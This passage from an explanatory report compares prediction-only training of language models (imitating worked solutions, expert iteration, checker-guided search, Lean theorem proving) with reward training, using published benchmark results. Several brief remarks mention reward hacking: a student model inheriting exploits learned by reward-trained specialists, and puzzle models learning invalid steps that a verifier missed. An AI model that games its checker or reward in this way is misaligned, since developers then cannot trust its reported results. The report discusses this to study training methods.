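| Reward-trained model, 16 attempts and an exact checker | 104,000 | 40% |

Without a checker, the base model solves fewer problems than the reward-trained model does in a single attempt, while using eight times as many tokens. With an exact checker, it does much better. In a larger run, it solved 20.8% of the problems within four attempts, slightly more than the reward-trained model solved in one, using about twice as many tokens.

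The base model's answers are also half as long as the reward-trained model's, so it gets twice as many attempts for the same number of tokens. With about 830,000 tokens per question, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems in 256 attempts, and the reward-trained model solved 57.1% in 128. These figures somewhat overstate the base model's ability, because with this many attempts some correct AIME answers will be lucky guesses.

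Reward training also takes computation, but a developer does it only once. Zhang and colleagues' run used about 471,000 attempts. If those averaged 3,000 tokens, the model generated 1.4 billion tokens in training. A vote of 16 from the base model uses about 45,000 more tokens per question than one attempt from the reward-trained model, so the extra tokens from voting would exceed those generated in training after roughly 31,000 questions. Including the computation for updating the parameters might make that number a few times larger, but a popular commercial model would still answer that many questions quickly.

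A buyer might therefore pay for the extra computation on a small number of valuable questions whose answers are easy to check, such as a missing step in a formal proof or a faster version of a heavily used program. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, 256 attempts at an AIME problem would cost about $1.66, which is far less than an hour of an engineer's time but too much for an everyday chat message. Karan and Du's rewrites also add delay because they have to run one after another, while separate attempts can run in parallel.

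### When the predictor has to judge itself

A proof checker is an exact verifier, and a thorough test suite is nearly one. Most questions in medicine, business or science have no comparable verifier, so a general prediction-only system would have to evaluate its own attempts.

The probability a model gives to a text is a poor indicator of whether the text is right. Ji and colleagues sampled 32 attempts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B at each MATH500 problem and selected the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This scored 68.4%, slightly below a single low-temperature attempt (69.0%) and far below a vote among 16 attempts (78.9%).

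Bengio's proposed Predictor would estimate the probability that an answer is true, which is more useful. But training with log loss improves average accuracy over the training data, while best-of-N depends on the few attempts with the highest estimates, where the worst overestimates are concentrated. A scaffold could reduce the effect of these overestimates by using few attempts, combining the estimates with a vote, or giving no answer when every estimate is low. LawZero's papers don't report how accurate the estimates would be, so results with exact checkers give only an upper limit on what a self-judging system could do with the same attempts.

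Extra computation at answer time also doesn't change the model, so the next similar question takes just as much computation. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes sharpening as a computational gain, because it makes good answers easier to sample without adding outside information. A developer can make the gain permanent through expert iteration, but the model is then prediction-only only in the broad sense.

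## Can a model learn to reason by imitating worked solutions instead?

Developers can improve how well a model does on a single attempt, without using rewards, by training it to imitate worked solutions. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it is strictly prediction-only if the collection of solutions is fixed. The results are excellent when a strong reasoning model wrote the solutions, but much weaker otherwise.

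### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning and imitation on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It trained another to imitate 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, without any reinforcement learning. LiveCodeBench, the last test below, consists of programming problems.

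| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that smaller models gain more from imitating a stronger model than from doing reinforcement learning themselves, and with far less compute. It adds that going beyond what humans can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1 itself, a much larger model that DeepSeek had already trained with rewards. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME problems, and the smaller model trained to imitate it came close but scored lower.

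Imitation also worked on models that may be too small to discover long reasoning on their own. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on its own 7- and 16-billion-parameter models, their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. *LIMR* (2025), however, found that reinforcement learning on well-chosen problems can be particularly effective for small models when data are limited. It matched the results of reinforcement learning on 8,523 problems by using a selected 1,389 of them.

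### Imitating about a thousand solutions

Two teams showed that far fewer solutions can be enough. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so neither team tested a pure base model.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a chain of thought for each. They dropped most questions that Qwen models could already answer, then chose 1,000 that covered 50 subject areas and tended to need long chains. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when a program stopped the model from finishing early and added "Wait" to make it continue.

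The choice of questions mattered. Training on 1,000 random questions gave a score of 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the selected questions. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is too close to 50.0% to count as a difference on a test of 30 problems.

The model improved greatly even though a grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions it imitated to be correct, so it probably learned a way of working more than it learned mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that prediction training had already given the model the ability to reason and that imitation activated it.

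In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817 solutions to raise the same model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%. This gain is not directly comparable with s1's because s1's team took the most probable answer once, while LIMO's averaged 16 random attempts. That difference in method put their starting scores 10 points apart.

A thousand solutions are enough only if the model already knows most of the mathematics. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the 817 solutions. This older model is the same size, but its prediction training had included a smaller amount of good mathematical text. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500, compared with the newer model's 94.8% on MATH500.

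Training on harder problems also worked better. Ye and colleagues had R1 solve three sets of 500 problems of differing difficulty, then trained a model on its solutions to each set. The model trained on past AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the one trained on easy problems.

### Who wrote the solutions?

The table lists the solutions that these teams imitated and the resulting scores on AIME 2024. All the models have 32 billion parameters.

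| Solutions imitated | Main source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 (DeepSeek) | R1 | not given | 72.6% |
| 114,000 (OpenThoughts) | R1 | 16.5% | 50.2% |
| 1,000 (s1) | Gemini Flash Thinking | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| 817 (LIMO) | R1, other models and people | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| 100,000 (NuminaMath) | not given | 16.5% | 6.5% |

In the successful cases, most or all of the solutions came from reasoning models. R1 learned its way of reasoning through reinforcement learning, and Gemini Flash Thinking is the same kind of model, though Google has published less about its training. These results show that training with log loss can transfer a reasoning skill from one model to another, but not that it can produce the skill in the first place.

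This also matters for safety, because a student that imitates a reward-trained model may copy unwanted tendencies that the rewards produced. A developer who gives up rewards but trains on R1's output still relies on the reward training that R1 received.

There is less evidence on solutions that don't come from a strong teacher model, and it is less favourable. DeepSeek's researchers say that models trained on a strong teacher's output consistently beat models trained directly on human-generated data. Ye and colleagues found that training on NuminaMath's step-by-step solutions, whose origin they don't state, lowered the model's average score on ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%. They attribute the drop to poor reasoning chains.

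One plausible reason is that published solutions leave out the search for a method. A textbook might begin "Substitute x = y + 1/y" without mentioning the three substitutions the writer tried and abandoned. A model that imitates the textbook learns to produce a clever step immediately, but not how to find one or what to do when a step fails. R1's solutions, by contrast, include false starts and checking.

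If that is right, the problem is the style of most human solutions, not their human origin. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels by how well they explained and checked their steps, whether a person or a model had written them. A model trained on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the worst. A large record of people thinking aloud might therefore work much better than textbook solutions, but none of these studies tested one.

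The loss function may also contribute. Log loss multiplies each token's update by 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is 100 when p is 0.01, but only 1.1 when p is 0.9. The least expected tokens in someone else's solution can therefore dominate the update. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes dynamic fine-tuning, a remedy by Wu and colleagues that cancels this factor by multiplying each token's update by p. In their test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary imitation lowered the AIME 2024 score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while the reweighted version raised it to 8.6%.

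Reweighted training is still prediction-only in the strict sense, since it only raises the probability of recorded text. But it no longer rewards accurate probabilities. If the next word is "yes" 70% of the time, the best model under the new objective gives "yes" a probability of 1. Reweighting would therefore be a poor fit for Scientist AI, which needs accurate estimates of uncertainty.

Expert iteration needs no stronger teacher, but in Abdulsalam's experiments with string puzzles it levelled off below reward training.

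The evidence that rewards can originate long reasoning is stronger. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The base model's training text therefore couldn't have included any reasoning model's chains of thought. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The web now contains a lot of text written by reasoning models, so a newer base model may have imitated reward-trained models without its developers intending it.

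### New rules and other subjects

A model might imitate solutions well and still fail when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. A jack counted as 10 during training, so 2, 3, 8 and a jack could give 10 + 8 + 2 × 3. In the test, a jack counted as 11, so the same cards needed a different answer, such as 11 + 8 + 2 + 3. The navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time.

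Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B by imitation, then continued with either reinforcement learning or more imitation. The table gives success rates under the new rules, with navigation measured per step.

| Task | Starting point | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
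| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The model's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to come more from answering "north" when the new rule required "left" than from losing its spatial reasoning. All the imitated examples followed one rule, so the model could reach a low log loss without reading the rule. The reward-trained copy had also practised under only one rule, but it could revise its attempts after a verifier commented on them. Chu and colleagues found that it still needed the first round of imitation to stabilise the format of its answers.

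*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* reports that the pattern persisted when the imitated examples contained errors, and attributes it to the training objective rather than the data. This makes overly clean data a less likely cause, but a lack of variety in the data could still be the cause.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions from Qwen3-32B that reached the right answer, and the other was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The averages below are calculated from the individual test scores, because the paper's printed average for the GRPO model on other reasoning tasks (60.0%) doesn't match those scores.

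| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Imitation carried over to some kinds of reasoning. The model trained by imitation scored 68.6% on a planning test, slightly more than the one trained by reinforcement learning. But on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, imitation lowered the score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%.

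The model's scores on non-reasoning tasks collapsed partly because of how it answered. It scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up information. The test usually asks for a yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. The model probably often failed to answer in a form the grader accepted. That is a fault in an assistant, but it's easier to fix than lost knowledge.

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities much less than imitation did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise describes a model that learns from its own attempts as inherently resistant to forgetting, even without a KL penalty. Huan and colleagues' measurements of the model's internal activations support this explanation less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the activations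 shifted almost as much under reinforcement learning (36.9) as under imitation (38.2), yet the scores differed by 32 points.

Several works dispute the general conclusion that imitation leads to memorisation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought, and that Huan and colleagues trained for relatively few passes through the data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which imitating chains of thought on varied prompts generalised better than reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that imitation can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, given enough data from a suitable source.

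For example, LIMO's 817 training problems included none in Chinese, yet the model's score on a Chinese graduate entrance exam rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. The early failures therefore seem to come largely from narrow data and short solutions. Imitation still depends on a teacher, though, because reasoning models supply the long and varied chains of thought.

The survey also reports that some published improvements over the usual sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement learning came from bugs in the training software. Once researchers fixed the bugs, the usual sequence did best.

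### How laboratories merge reward-trained specialists

In 2026, several laboratories used reinforcement learning to produce skills, then used imitation to combine them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist models, each trained with rewards in its own field, and a single student that then learned from all twelve. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same approach with seven specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it with two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness and safety. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), DeepSeek and Nvidia also use the method, and *SMOPD* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi does too.

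The method is on-policy distillation. The student writes its own attempt at a problem, and the specialist for that field acts as the teacher, giving the probability it assigns to each token the student wrote. Suppose that at one point the student gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "but" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the student writes "so", the signal in Motif 3's version is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.10, and training makes "so" less likely at that point. If it writes "but", the signal is ln(0.8/0.4), or about +0.69, and training makes "but" more likely.

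No verifier checks the answer at this stage. Solar Open 2's developers say adding a reward would be largely redundant, because each specialist's reward is already implicit in its probabilities. They also say reward hacking cannot occur at this stage. The student could still learn any exploit a specialist had learned earlier.

On-policy distillation isn't prediction-only in either sense, because the teacher scores the student's attempts and lowers the probability of some of them. Ordinary distillation from a fixed dataset may work as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned ordinary distillation matched on-policy distillation, and averaging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gain. Strictly prediction-only training may therefore be enough to merge skills, though producing those skills still required training with rewards.

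### Why a checker might still help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) examines why training a language model directly on a dataset often works less well than one common form of reinforcement learning. In that form, developers first train a reward model on the dataset, then train the language model to score well with it. The result is puzzling because neither the reward model nor the attempts that the language model writes can contain more information than the dataset does, so direct training ought to work at least as well.

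The explanation they find best supported is that checking is often easier than generating. Confirming that a completed sudoku is valid is easier than completing one, and a rule for checking is also simpler to learn. If there are a thousand possible checkers and a trillion possible solvers, and each example rules out half of the wrong ones, identifying the right checker takes about 10 examples, while identifying the right solver directly takes about 40. Once a developer has the checker, reinforcement learning can search for a solver that satisfies it, which takes computation but no further data.

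The advantage can be even larger in mathematics and programming, because a proof checker or test suite already exists and needs no examples.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur et al., 2025) compares methods that copy successful chains of thought with methods that use a verifier, given the same amount of data and computation. It proves that, under two conditions, the advantage of using a verifier grows with the permitted answer length.

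One condition is that the base model's correct solutions vary widely in length and style. If a problem has twenty correct solutions that look quite different, a model that copies them has to learn how often each appears and how each continues, while a model trained with a verifier can settle on one that it executes reliably. The other is that some of the base model's attempts are clearly better than its average. If nearly all of them fail, there are few good ones for the verifier to select. Setlur and colleagues also found the advantage of training with a verifier in experiments with models of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

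Both arguments support using a checker more than they support using rewards. Setlur and colleagues count search guided by a verifier among the better methods, and that includes best-of-N selection with a proof checker. Expert iteration also uses a checker, and it is prediction-only in the broad sense. Bengio's Predictor would be a learned checker, and a scaffold could use it to search for answers. The theory is therefore a stronger objection to copying a fixed set of solutions than to Scientist AI, provided that the Predictor's judgements are accurate and the search doesn't need too much compute.

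### How much information an attempt provides

Reward training has a large cost that these arguments leave out. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the chance of success is s, the average information in bits is

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s),

which is 0.47 at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%. Imitation provides a signal at every token. With an average log loss of 0.3, or 0.43 bits per token, a 10,000-token solution carries about 4,300 bits.

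In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The loss grows with task length, because an attempt of a million tokens still ends in a single score.

However, the bits in a score are more useful on average, because they measure exactly what the developer wants to improve, while most of the information in a worked solution concerns wording. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its right-or-wrong scores carried at most about 5.3 million bits (0.66 megabytes), yet training on them raised its AIME accuracy by 62 points. Getting so little information from each attempt makes reward training expensive, but it doesn't by itself limit what a model can learn.

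It also helps explain why laboratories train specialists with rewards and then distil them. On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own attempts, as reinforcement learning does, but provides a signal at every token, an advantage that the company Thinking Machines also emphasised in 2025. Solar Open 2's developers needed only one attempt per problem at this stage, where GRPO requires a group. Distillation requires a model that already has the skill, so the laboratories still have to run the slow search when they train the specialists.

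## How does theorem proving by prediction and proof checking work?

In formal theorem proving, a program checks every step of a proof. A developer can therefore pair this nearly perfect checker with a model trained only to predict, and see how much mathematics the two can do without rewards.

### Goals, tactics and the kernel

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, one such program, the user starts with a goal, which is the statement to prove. For example, the goal might be to show that a + b is even, where a and b are even natural numbers. The user then types a tactic, a command that carries out one proof step and replaces the goal with new ones.

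A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so a good first tactic rewrites a as 2c and b as 2d. The new goal is to show that 2c + 2d is even. The next tactic has to supply the whole number that 2c + 2d is twice, which is c + d. This leaves the goal 2c + 2d = 2(c + d). A tactic named "ring", which does routine algebra, proves it, and no goals remain.

Some tactics turn one goal into several, all of which need proofs. Induction on a, for example, creates one goal to prove the statement when a is 0 and another to prove that if it holds for one value of a, it holds for the next.

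Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so Lean doesn't rely on them to be correct. They build a detailed low-level proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the whole proof. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model chose the tactics.

Metamath, another proof assistant, is simpler still. Its checker takes only several hundred lines of code, according to *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020). But Metamath has no high-level tactics like "ring", so proving the sum of two nine-digit numbers takes about 48 steps.

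### GPT-f

A prover can't list every possible tactic the way a chess program can list every legal move, because a tactic may contain any mathematical expression, such as c + d above. Polu and Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, had a language model write the tactics. Their prover, GPT-f, works in Metamath.

GPT-f was trained on web text, then on mathematics and code, and finally on about 3 million proof steps from Metamath's main library. Each proof-step example gave a goal followed by the next step in the recorded proof, and training used the ordinary log loss. Up to this point, GPT-f's training is strictly prediction-only.

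To prove a new statement, GPT-f runs a best-first search. It keeps a list of open goals and scores each by the sum of the log probabilities of the tactics that led to it. In each round, it takes the goal with the highest score, samples 32 tactics from the model, discards duplicates and any the checker rejects, and adds the resulting goals to the list. A search lasts up to 128 rounds.

The table shows how such a search might prove the theorem about even numbers. The probabilities are invented, and the table shows only one or two tactics per goal for simplicity.

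| Round | Goal | Tactic | Probability | Total log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b is even | Induction on a | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 1 | a + b is even | Write a = 2c, b = 2d | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| 2 | Induction: a is 0 | Simplify | 0.9 | −0.80 (proved) |
| 3 | Induction: from a to a + 1 | Rearrange | 0.2 | −2.30 |
| 4 | 2c + 2d is even | Supply c + d | 0.6 | −1.71 |
| 5 | 2c + 2d = 2(c + d) | Ring | 0.9 | −1.82 (proved) |

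The model gives induction the highest probability, 0.5, so the search tries that first. The case where a is 0 is easy. The other case is harder because a is odd when a + 1 is even, and the induction assumption applies only when a is even. The best tactic there has a probability of only 0.2, which brings the total to ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 = −2.30. The second branch now has the highest score, at ln 0.3 = −1.20. Two more steps on that branch finish the proof, with a total of ln 0.3 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.9 = −1.82.

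Search can recover from a poor first guess, but only if the right tactic is among the samples. A tactic with a 1% probability will be missing from 32 samples about 72% of the time.

### Predicting which goals can be proved

The log-probability score has two weaknesses. Each extra step lowers it, so the search tends to spread out over shallow goals instead of following one line of argument. It also measures how likely the model is to choose a tactic, not whether the resulting goal has a proof.

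Polu and Sutskever therefore added a second prediction. After running many searches, they labelled every goal visited with "P" if it was proved and "N" if it wasn't, and trained the model with log loss to predict the letter. A goal's score became its predicted probability of "P", multiplied by the same probability for any other goals created by the same tactic.

In the example, suppose the model gives the two induction goals probabilities of 0.98 and 0.05, for a joint score of 0.049. If the model gives the goal "2c + 2d is even" a probability of 0.8, the search goes directly to the second branch.

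They also added the proofs GPT-f had found to its training data and repeated the process. The table shows the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each version proved.

| Training | Smaller model (160 million parameters) | Larger model (about 700 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded proofs only | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| Two rounds of adding its own proofs | 38.3% | 43.2% |
| Two rounds of adding its own proofs and the P/N labels | 40.7% | 47.2% |

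The best earlier system for Metamath had proved 21.2%. The second row is prediction-only in the broad sense. The third goes slightly further because its data include goals from failed branches, but every update still raises the probability of a true label, which records whether a particular search proved a particular goal. Most of the larger model's gain came from these labels. A predictor can therefore learn from failure without any training step that lowers the probability of a failed attempt.

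The labels are flawed because "N" means only that the search didn't prove the goal, which may still be true. If the model wrongly gives a goal a low score, the search may never reach it, and the resulting "N" then seems to confirm the score. GPT-f's training reduces this problem by keeping the "P" whenever searches disagree about a goal.

### Training on the prover's own proofs

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, moved the method to Lean, where proofs are typically a tenth as long as in Metamath, and built a full expert-iteration loop:

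1. A model trained on human proofs searches for a proof of each of about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library.
2. A program keeps the successful searches, removes duplicate steps, and adds the rest to the human proofs.
3. The researchers train the initial model again on the enlarged collection and use the result for the next round.

After eight rounds of this, the model proved 62.6% of held-out mathlib theorems in a single search, up from 56.3%. By then, more than 90% of its training data came from its own searches. The loop is prediction-only in the broad sense.

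The researchers compared the loop with running more searches using the same model. For the same total computation, the loop proved more theorems, and its lead grew over time. The difference was clearest on 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. The researchers supplied proofs for only 100 separate, easy inequalities. The loop eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, while repeated search with the unchanged model proved none. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that imitating accepted proofs can enable a model to prove theorems that it would not prove through extra sampling with similar computation.

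The loop needs theorem statements of varied difficulty because a prover, unlike a chess program playing itself, has no opponent that improves along with it. Writing statements in Lean takes much less effort than writing full proofs. Most of the resources go to running and training the model. The largest version of the loop used the equivalent of about 2,000 days on a single A100 graphics processor. Even so, these models rarely managed more than two or three difficult steps in a row, a limit that later provers have far surpassed.

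### Why theorem proving is a fair test

In most fields, a prediction-only system has to recognise a good answer as well as produce one, and its judge will accept some wrong ones. In theorem proving, a sound proof-checking kernel accepts no invalid proofs, however rare the valid ones are. If a prover trained without rewards falls short, it must be because it didn't find a valid proof.

In Abdulsalam's string puzzles, the model learned invalid steps that its verifier had missed. Lean checks every step, so missed errors can't explain any shortcomings of expert iteration in theorem proving.

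A correct proof is also legitimate training data for any predictor, because its validity depends only on the axioms, not on who found it or why. This includes proofs found by a reward-trained system, though a model that learns from them still gets part of its skill from rewards.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author intended. Polu and colleagues' prover solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the Lean version of one was much weaker than the original. Proofs can also rely on extra axioms. Before Polu and Sutskever submitted 23 shortened proofs to the Metamath library, they checked that none did.

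Theorem proving is also an unusually favourable setting for this approach. A prover can abandon a bad step without penalty, and nothing it tries affects the outside world. Failure would therefore be hard to blame on the setting, and success would be only weak evidence that the approach works in fields without a checker.

### Where selection enters

Choosing which proofs to keep acts like a reward, as it did with the archive of won chess games. In the example theorem, the model starts with induction half the time. If only the other first step leads to finished proofs, only proofs that start that way enter the next round's data, and the new model will start that way more often.

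Polu and colleagues' loop also selects for short proofs. Instead of the P/N prediction, their model estimates how many steps a goal's proof will take, using eleven categories. The score runs from 0 for a goal with no proof to 1 for one with a very short proof, and a proof of more than 20 steps counts as 0.1. A goal certain to have a proof that long therefore scores lower than one with a 20% chance of a very short proof and an 80% chance of none, which scores 0.2. Over the rounds, the average length of proofs found for the training theorems fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0.

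The researchers wanted shorter proofs. This preference is fairly harmless in mathematics because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, however short. With a weaker checker, the same preference could favour answers that are short because they leave out something important.

Keeping only successes can also mislead a system that estimates truth. Suppose half of all candidate lemmas are true, but the record contains only those that a prover managed to prove. A predictor that treats the record as a random sample will estimate that nearly every lemma is true. Bengio and colleagues account for this in their formal model of Scientist AI by treating which statement enters the dataset as a variable. The Predictor can then learn that a lemma is in the record because someone proved it.

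### Bengio's essay on an AI mathematician

Before Scientist AI, Bengio considered a different design for mathematics. In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Whitammer (2024) ask how a system could discover interesting theorems rather than prove theorems that people supply. The reference list of *Math Takes Two* (2026), a paper on testing mathematical reasoning, gives the second author's name as Nikolay Malkin, not Whitammer.

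Their main hypothesis is that a good collection of theorems compresses mathematics, meaning that it is short but many other provable statements follow from it in a few steps. If 200 out of 1,000 statements of interest can be proved within five steps from the current library, a theorem that raises this number to 500 is more useful than one of the same length that raises it to 210. Joining many theorems into one long statement doesn't help, because the result takes about as much space as the separate theorems.

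Bengio and Whitammer also suggest looking for surprising theorems, because settling a conjecture provides the most information when the system is least sure whether it's true.

The design doesn't rely on prediction alone. A generative flow network would propose conjectures, rewarded for interesting ones, and reinforcement learning would then help find proofs, with lemmas as intermediate goals. Bengio and Whitammer favour reinforcement learning here partly because a model that imitates human proofs can't learn from theorems without proofs. That objection applies to strict prediction, but Polu and colleagues' loop had already learned from statements without proofs, training only by imitating proofs the checker accepted.

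The essay shows that in 2024 the leading advocate of prediction-only AI saw a role for rewards in mathematics. It contains no experiments, so it isn't evidence that rewards are necessary.

### Proofs and proof sketches in Scientist AI

Scientist AI's training data would include proven theorems as facts, and a theorem whose proof Lean has accepted clearly qualifies. An unchecked claim in a journal article would presumably go in as a communication act.

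A proof sketch, by contrast, is a possible explanation that the Explainer proposes and the Predictor assesses. The system can return the sketch with its answer so that people can inspect the reasoning.

This arrangement resembles GPT-f, with the Explainer in place of the model that proposes tactics and the Predictor in place of the one that scores goals. However, GPT-f's score predicts whether a search will succeed, while the Predictor estimates whether a statement is true. GPT-f also multiplies the probabilities of separate goals as if they were independent. If two goals each have a 50% chance of being true and are either both true or both false, GPT-f's score is 0.25, but the chance that both are true is 0.5. The Predictor can reach the correct figure by estimating the second goal's probability assuming the first is true.

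Even good estimates of whether each step is right can't replace Lean's kernel. If a proof sketch has 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole sketch has only a 36% chance of being right. A scaffold could instead pass each step to a prover and have Lean check the result.

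## How do theorem provers trained without rewards compare with those trained with them?

The clearest evidence comes from two provers whose developers published scores from just before and after a reinforcement learning stage. That stage raised scores by at most about four percentage points, and on some tests it didn't raise them at all. But these provers date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the much stronger ones released since is known to have been trained without rewards.

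Many of the scores come from miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems written in Lean. Its test half has 244 problems, so each is worth 0.41 percentage points. An attempt here usually means a complete proof that the model writes in one go and Lean then checks.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter base model trained on mathematical text and code, including Lean. They trained it to imitate proofs from Lean's main library and from several rounds of expert iteration, after a larger DeepSeek model had added explanatory comments. At that point the prover had been trained only to predict, in the broad sense. They then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on about 4,500 theorems that it could already prove some of the time, with a reward of 1 for each proof Lean accepted.

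The table compares the two versions on miniF2F and on ProofNet, whose test half has 186 undergraduate-level theorems.

| Test | Attempts | Before rewards | After rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 32 | 48.2% | 50.0% | +1.8 |
| miniF2F | 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% | +1.2 |
| miniF2F | 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% | +1.6 |
| miniF2F | 25,600 | 55.8% | 58.4% | +2.6 |
| miniF2F | 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% | +2.8 |
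| ProofNet | 128 | 15.9% | 18.2% | +2.3 |
| ProofNet | 3,200 | 21.0% | 22.0% | +1.0 |
| ProofNet | 25,600 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 0 |

The gap closed on ProofNet as attempts grew, but not on miniF2F. A gap that remains at 102,400 attempts is better evidence of new ability than a gap at 32. If rewards raise the success rate per attempt on a problem from 5% to 10%, the chance of solving it within 32 attempts rises from 81% to 97%, but both versions are practically certain to solve it within 3,200. At 102,400 attempts, the versions can differ much only on problems that the one trained without rewards solves about once in 100,000 attempts or less often.

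Xin and colleagues conclude that rewards improved the prover's underlying ability, not just its chance of producing proofs it could already find. They may be right, but the largest gap in the table is seven problems, and the gap disappeared on the other test.

The version trained without rewards needed 128 attempts to match what the reward-trained version did in 32, so rewards cut the attempts needed by about three-quarters. With tree search and a mix of two prompts, the version without rewards reached 60.2% on miniF2F in 204,800 model calls, the same score the reward-trained version got from 102,400 attempts without tree search. But search also helped the reward-trained version, which stayed up to 4.1 points ahead with equal numbers of calls.

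Imitation training raised scores far more than rewards did. With 128 attempts, the base model scored 29.7% on miniF2F, imitation raised this to 50.4%, and rewards raised it to 51.6%. Even with 6,400 attempts, the base model, which is prediction-only in the strict sense, reached only 42.2%, less than the imitation-trained model scored with 32.

### Goedel-Prover

In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the same base model but gave it many more theorems to practise on. They trained language models to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, used them to produce 1.64 million formal statements, and added 140,000 from an existing collection. They then ran eight rounds of expert iteration.

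The resulting prover scored 57.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts. The reward-trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scored 50.0% with 32 attempts and 54.9% with 3,200. Practising on more theorems without rewards therefore helped much more than DeepSeek's reward stage.

This result isn't entirely free of rewards, because the first-round proofs came from the reward-trained DeepSeek prover. That prover was less than two points better than its earlier version. Starting from the earlier version would probably have led to a similar result, but Lin and colleagues didn't report trying it.

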